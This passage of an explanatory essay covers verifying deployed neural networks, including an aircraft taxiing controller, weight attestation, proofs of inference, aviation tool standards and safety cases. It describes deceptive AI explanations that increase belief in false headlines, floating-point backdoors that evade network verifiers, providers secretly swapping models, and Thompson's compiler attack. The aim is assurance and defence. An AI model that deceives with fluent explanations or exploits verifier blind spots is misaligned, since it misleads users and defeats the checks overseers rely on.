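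A program could still check part of an explanation that satisfies Article 86. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that her income and two missed payments were enough for the system to recommend refusal, even if her other answers had varied within stated limits. A verifier could prove this using a method like VeriX, which finds the parts of an image that guarantee a network's decision. The bank would still have to explain what its staff did with the recommendation.

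### Readable explanations that mislead

People can also understand an explanation and be wrong to believe it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (2024). In an online experiment, 1,192 participants judged news headlines after an AI system had labelled them true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and doubt about true ones more than an incorrect label alone did. A tendency to think analytically did not reliably protect participants, although they found an explanation less credible when its reasons did not logically support its conclusion.

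The participants were judging headlines, and a specialist with weeks to investigate an AI system should do better. But an assurance reviewer may face the same problem when an interpretability agent's report is fluent and false, which is another reason to test the report's claims on the network.

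## The chain of trust for a deployed AI system

People who rely on an AI system care about the copy that is running, on its own hardware and with inputs that no researcher chose. A proof or a well-tested explanation applies to that copy only if several other claims are true, and most of them are not mathematical.

### A network that steers an aircraft

Boeing has developed an experimental system that uses a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in a flight simulator, found several kinds of failure and retrained the network to remove some of them. Such testing can't rule out further failures. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried to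 rule out failures in a smaller network with the same job.

A camera on the wing of a Cessna takes a picture, which software shrinks to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network uses these pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, which turns the aircraft back towards the centreline.

The claim is that the aircraft stays on the runway, meaning that p stays between −10 and 10 metres. Nobody can define "every picture that looks like a runway" for a verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to produce the camera's view at a given p and θ, with two extra inputs for details such as the painted dashes. They joined the generator to the controller, divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each cell. They then used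 another program to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next. They found that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error will stay on it, for every picture the generator can produce.

Anyone who wants to rely on this result in a real aircraft needs eight things to be true.

| What has to be true | Evidence | What people trust | What a person still reads |
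|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft runs the weights that were analysed | Matching fingerprints of the two files | The fingerprint method and whoever reports the result | Which file the fingerprint covers |
| The mathematics matches the running arithmetic | A bound on rounding errors, or exact integer arithmetic | A description of the processor | The assumed precision and order of operations |
| The statement captures the requirement | Expert review and known cases | The reviewers' judgement | The definitions of position, runway and failure |
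| The explanation supports the statement | The verifier's bounds for every cell | The argument that connects the cells | That argument |
| The checker is sound | A proof about the checker, or tests | The logic behind it | The theorem that it never accepts a false claim |
| Its compiler and hardware work | The same result from different compilers and machines | That they don't share a fault | The checker's source code |
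| The system stays within the assumed conditions | Trials on real runways and a monitor in use | The generator and the sensors | The list of conditions |
| A person accepts the argument | A safety case and the reviewers' questions | The reviewers' competence and independence | The whole argument around the checked part |

### Which weights are running

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing a model's behaviour can't establish which model it is. Providers of hosted models also have reasons to make substitutions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways they can save money, including switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights with less precision and skipping layers.

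A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. If the analysts publish the hash of the weights they verified, a mechanic can compute the hash of the file on the aircraft and compare the two. When the airline controls the computer, a match is nearly enough to establish that the aircraft is using the verified weights.

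A customer of a hosted model can't inspect the computer it runs on, and a dishonest provider could hash one file and run another. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains remote attestation, in which the processor measures the code and data it loads and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected software hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash so that a regulator can check which model ran.

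*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to safety tests. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to the model's hash. It can later sign another record linking the model and its test result to a particular prompt and response. One version tests a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits, while the provider deploys the full model. Testing the copy may be reasonable for a benchmark score, but a proof about the copy would not automatically cover the full model.

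Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. Song writes that attestation depends on the maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing. Song also notes that the method works only on particular processors.

### Proofs that an answer came from a given model

In a proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash does, and later sends a proof that those weights produced a given answer. This method doesn't depend on trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions two threats it would address: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, and an attacker who tampers with the text.

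These systems typically express the computation as equations between polynomials, using numbers that wrap round at a large prime. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the verifier picks one of 2¹²⁴ points at random, a false equation holds at that point with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The verifier can therefore check a large computation at a few random points without repeating it.

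Wrapping creates a loophole because an equation might hold after wrapping even though it is false for ordinary whole numbers. The same problem could arise in a policy for packet filters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) closes the loophole by also proving that the quantities are too small to wrap. Under a standard assumption about hash functions, the probability that a false proof passes is about 2⁻¹⁰³.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proving takes about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The table compares three systems. zkLLM dates from 2024, and FlashProve is Anthropic's. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and Song.

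| System | Model size (parameters) | Cost of proving | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One inference |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Every token of a reply |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt normally | By default, one next token |

With Sable, generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an audit but expensive for every conversation, and takes up 135 mebibytes. About 20,000 such proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Its designers proved the protocol sound in Lean, but they have only tested the programs that implement it.

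Sampling takes less computation. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song wants the chance of cheating successfully to stay below one in a trillion even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. Meeting that target takes 105 samples from each of three categories if σ is 1/2, and 691 from each if σ is 1/10. The default is 1/2, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Song considers this tolerable because common cheats, such as using a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation.

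Exact proofs have another drawback. Sable proves the output of an integer version of the model, so the provider must serve that version instead of the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version ranks the same next token highest as the original does at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. It answers 81.8 percent of questions correctly on the exam benchmark MMLU, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. The two versions are similar, but safety tests of the original were run on a slightly different model from the one being served. Song's method instead checks the model as it normally runs, allowing for rounding.

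A proof of inference identifies the model that answered. It provides no evidence that the answer was safe.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1.

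An attacker can build a backdoor out of this difference. Szász and colleagues gave a digit classifier extra neurons that detect how the computer adds. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 percent with 32-bit numbers. Another version's accuracy switched between the same two values on one graphics processor, depending on whether it processed ten images at a time or one. Every verifier they tested, including DeepZ, missed at least two of the backdoors. Katz and colleagues had used a modified version of DeepZ for the taxiing network.

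Even a formally verified checker can fail this way. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined one that certifies an image if

margin > L × ε,

where the margin is the gap between the network's highest score and any other, L bounds how fast that gap can change, and ε is the largest permitted change to the image. For ordinary networks, Murray found no false certificates among test images at the usual values of ε. Murray then took a digit classifier, added a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect again. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel. On a computer, the large numbers leave rounding errors behind. The network's accuracy hardly changed, and the checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but for 24 of them Murray found a permitted change that altered the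 answer. For a similar network that classifies colour photographs, 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin that allows for the worst rounding error. Rocq checked the theory, but the program that applies it is written in Python and has not been verified.

The taxiing network's estimates only need to be accurate to a fraction of a metre, so rounding is probably a minor concern unless somebody has tampered with the weights. Quantisation could matter more. If the steering formula's coefficients could only be stored as multiples of 0.05, they would become 0.75 and 0.45. When p and θ are both 10, the angle would change from −11.8 to −12. That error is small, but in a network similar errors pass through many layers. The simplest solution is to verify the quantised weights. If they run in exact integer arithmetic, as Sable's do, the order of addition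 no longer matters either.

The aircraft's motion is also idealised. Katz and colleagues modelled it in discrete time steps, whereas *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyses the same system in continuous time.

### From the requirement to the checker

The taxiing claim is unusually easy to read, but someone still has to check what p measures. If it is the position of the aircraft's centre, a wheel on one side will leave the runway before p reaches 10. A pilot might notice this problem at once, but no proof checker would detect it. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), an industry partner supplied the safety properties for a related system, so at least people who know aircraft chose them.

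The proof rests on the list of bounds for the cells and a short argument that an aircraft in one cell can only move to certain others. A person can read the argument and let a program check the bounds. The proof doesn't rely on an account of how the network recognises a runway. The circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified for a taxiing network could help only with a narrower claim, because they match the network near particular images.

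The verifier is the weakest link in this part of the chain, because Katz and colleagues did not make it produce certificates that a separate, verified checker could examine.

### Trusting trust

A checker with flawless source code can still go wrong if its compiler inserts a fault. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how an attacker could cause this deliberately in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". The attacker makes two changes to a compiler. The first makes it add a secret password when it compiles the login program. The second makes it add both changes again when it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then removes the changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but every new version built with the altered compiler will still contain both changes. The same method could make a proof checker accept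 any file that contained a certain word.

David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is a suspect compiler that is normally built by compiling its own source code, S, with itself, and T is an unrelated compiler.

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, should behave as S specifies, but its machine code will differ from A's because T translates differently.
2. Compile S again, this time with X, to produce Y.
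3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If the compiler A corresponds to its source S, and compiling the same source always gives the same output, Y and A are identical. A hidden trick in A would make them differ unless T contained a matching trick. People still have to read S, because the test only shows that A matches S.

The problem is relevant to proof checking because much of Lean is written in Lean. Lean's two verified kernels use different compilers, which applies the same idea to verdicts. De Moura also wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler. The equivalent precaution for hardware is to repeat the check on processors from different makers.

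### The runway outside the simulator

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. Their proof therefore does not cover snow or a dirty lens. They measured how closely the generator could reproduce the training images, but this does not test whether it can reproduce pictures from a real camera. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra inputs from the proof, because those values often gave distorted pictures.

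*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that lighting, weather and camera faults vary in service. *SAVER* (2024) tested the system with random noise added to the images. An aircraft that started 5 metres off centre, with a heading error of 10 degrees, was less than 90 percent likely to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof doesn't cover the noisy images and the aircraft was still on the runway.

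Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, which makes it easier for a person to see what range of conditions a proof would cover. The generator also draws the runway more accurately than the older ones. But they too trained it on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it with the real camera. Trials on real runways have to supply evidence of that connection, and a monitor has to detect when conditions leave the permitted range.

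### How aviation approves a tool

Aviation already has rules for relying on a program's output. The 2011 standard DO-330 sets out how to qualify a software tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for a particular use. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody otherwise checks its output.

The requirements for a tool depend on what an error in the tool could do. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, a tool that generates part of the software needs the strictest of five levels, TQL-1, because it could introduce a fault. A tool that only looks for faults can do less damage, so it needs only TQL-5, the least strict. If the developer also uses its results to justify skipping other work, the tool needs TQL-4.

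If a neural network verifier produced certificates, a developer would need to qualify only the small program that checks them.

A companion standard, DO-333, covers formal methods. The developer must justify that the method is sound, and must state and justify every assumption. Proofs can then replace some reviews and tests, and Airbus has used them in place of some unit tests. But some testing on the actual hardware is still required, which helps catch wrong assumptions about compilers and processors.

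Katz and colleagues' result would need more work to meet this standard, particularly on rounding and the generator. Aviation software rules also call for developers to trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for an individual weight.

### A safety case with a machine-checked part

A safety case can include the proof as one piece of evidence among several. Safety cases commonly consist of claims, evidence for them, and arguments connecting the two. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues used this structure in a template for arguing that an AI model can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

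For the aircraft, the main claim would be that the system does not steer it off the runway during permitted operations. Each link in the chain would have its own claim beneath that one. The entry for the proof would contain the exact statement proved, the hash of the weights, the certificate, and the checkers' versions and results. A program could rerun the check whenever a weight changed and mark the claim as unsupported if the check failed. A named person would have to judge whether a new airport's runway was similar enough to the old one, because the program could not.

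A reviewer does not need to read the certificate but should be able to explain what would make it irrelevant. The tests of understanding that Barrett and colleagues propose could include questions about this, such as whether the proof still holds after a camera is replaced.

The reviewers' time is usually better spent on the weak links than on the checker. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the statement fails to capture the requirement, and a one-in-a-million chance that the checker has accepted a false proof. If the two are independent, the chance that both links hold is

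0.95 × 0.999999 = 0.94999905.

A perfect checker would raise this probability to 0.95, a gain of about one in a million. Halving the 5% chance of a wrong statement would instead raise it to about 0.975, a gain roughly 26,000 times as large.

Adding other links lowers the figure. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the aircraft will meet conditions outside the proof, a 0.5 percent chance that the arithmetic differs in a way that matters and a 0.1 percent chance that the wrong weights are running. The chance that every link holds is then about 85 percent if the failures are independent. Related failures could change that figure, but the chance that at least one link fails can't exceed 15.6 percent, the sum of the separate chances.

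These percentages are invented. If a link broke, the proof would no longer give a reason to expect the aircraft to stay on the runway, though it might stay on anyway. The developers can add protection that doesn't depend on the chain, such as a monitor that uses satellite positioning and brakes if the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. If the monitor failed once in a hundred times, independently of everything else, the chance of losing both protections would be at most about 0.16 percent.
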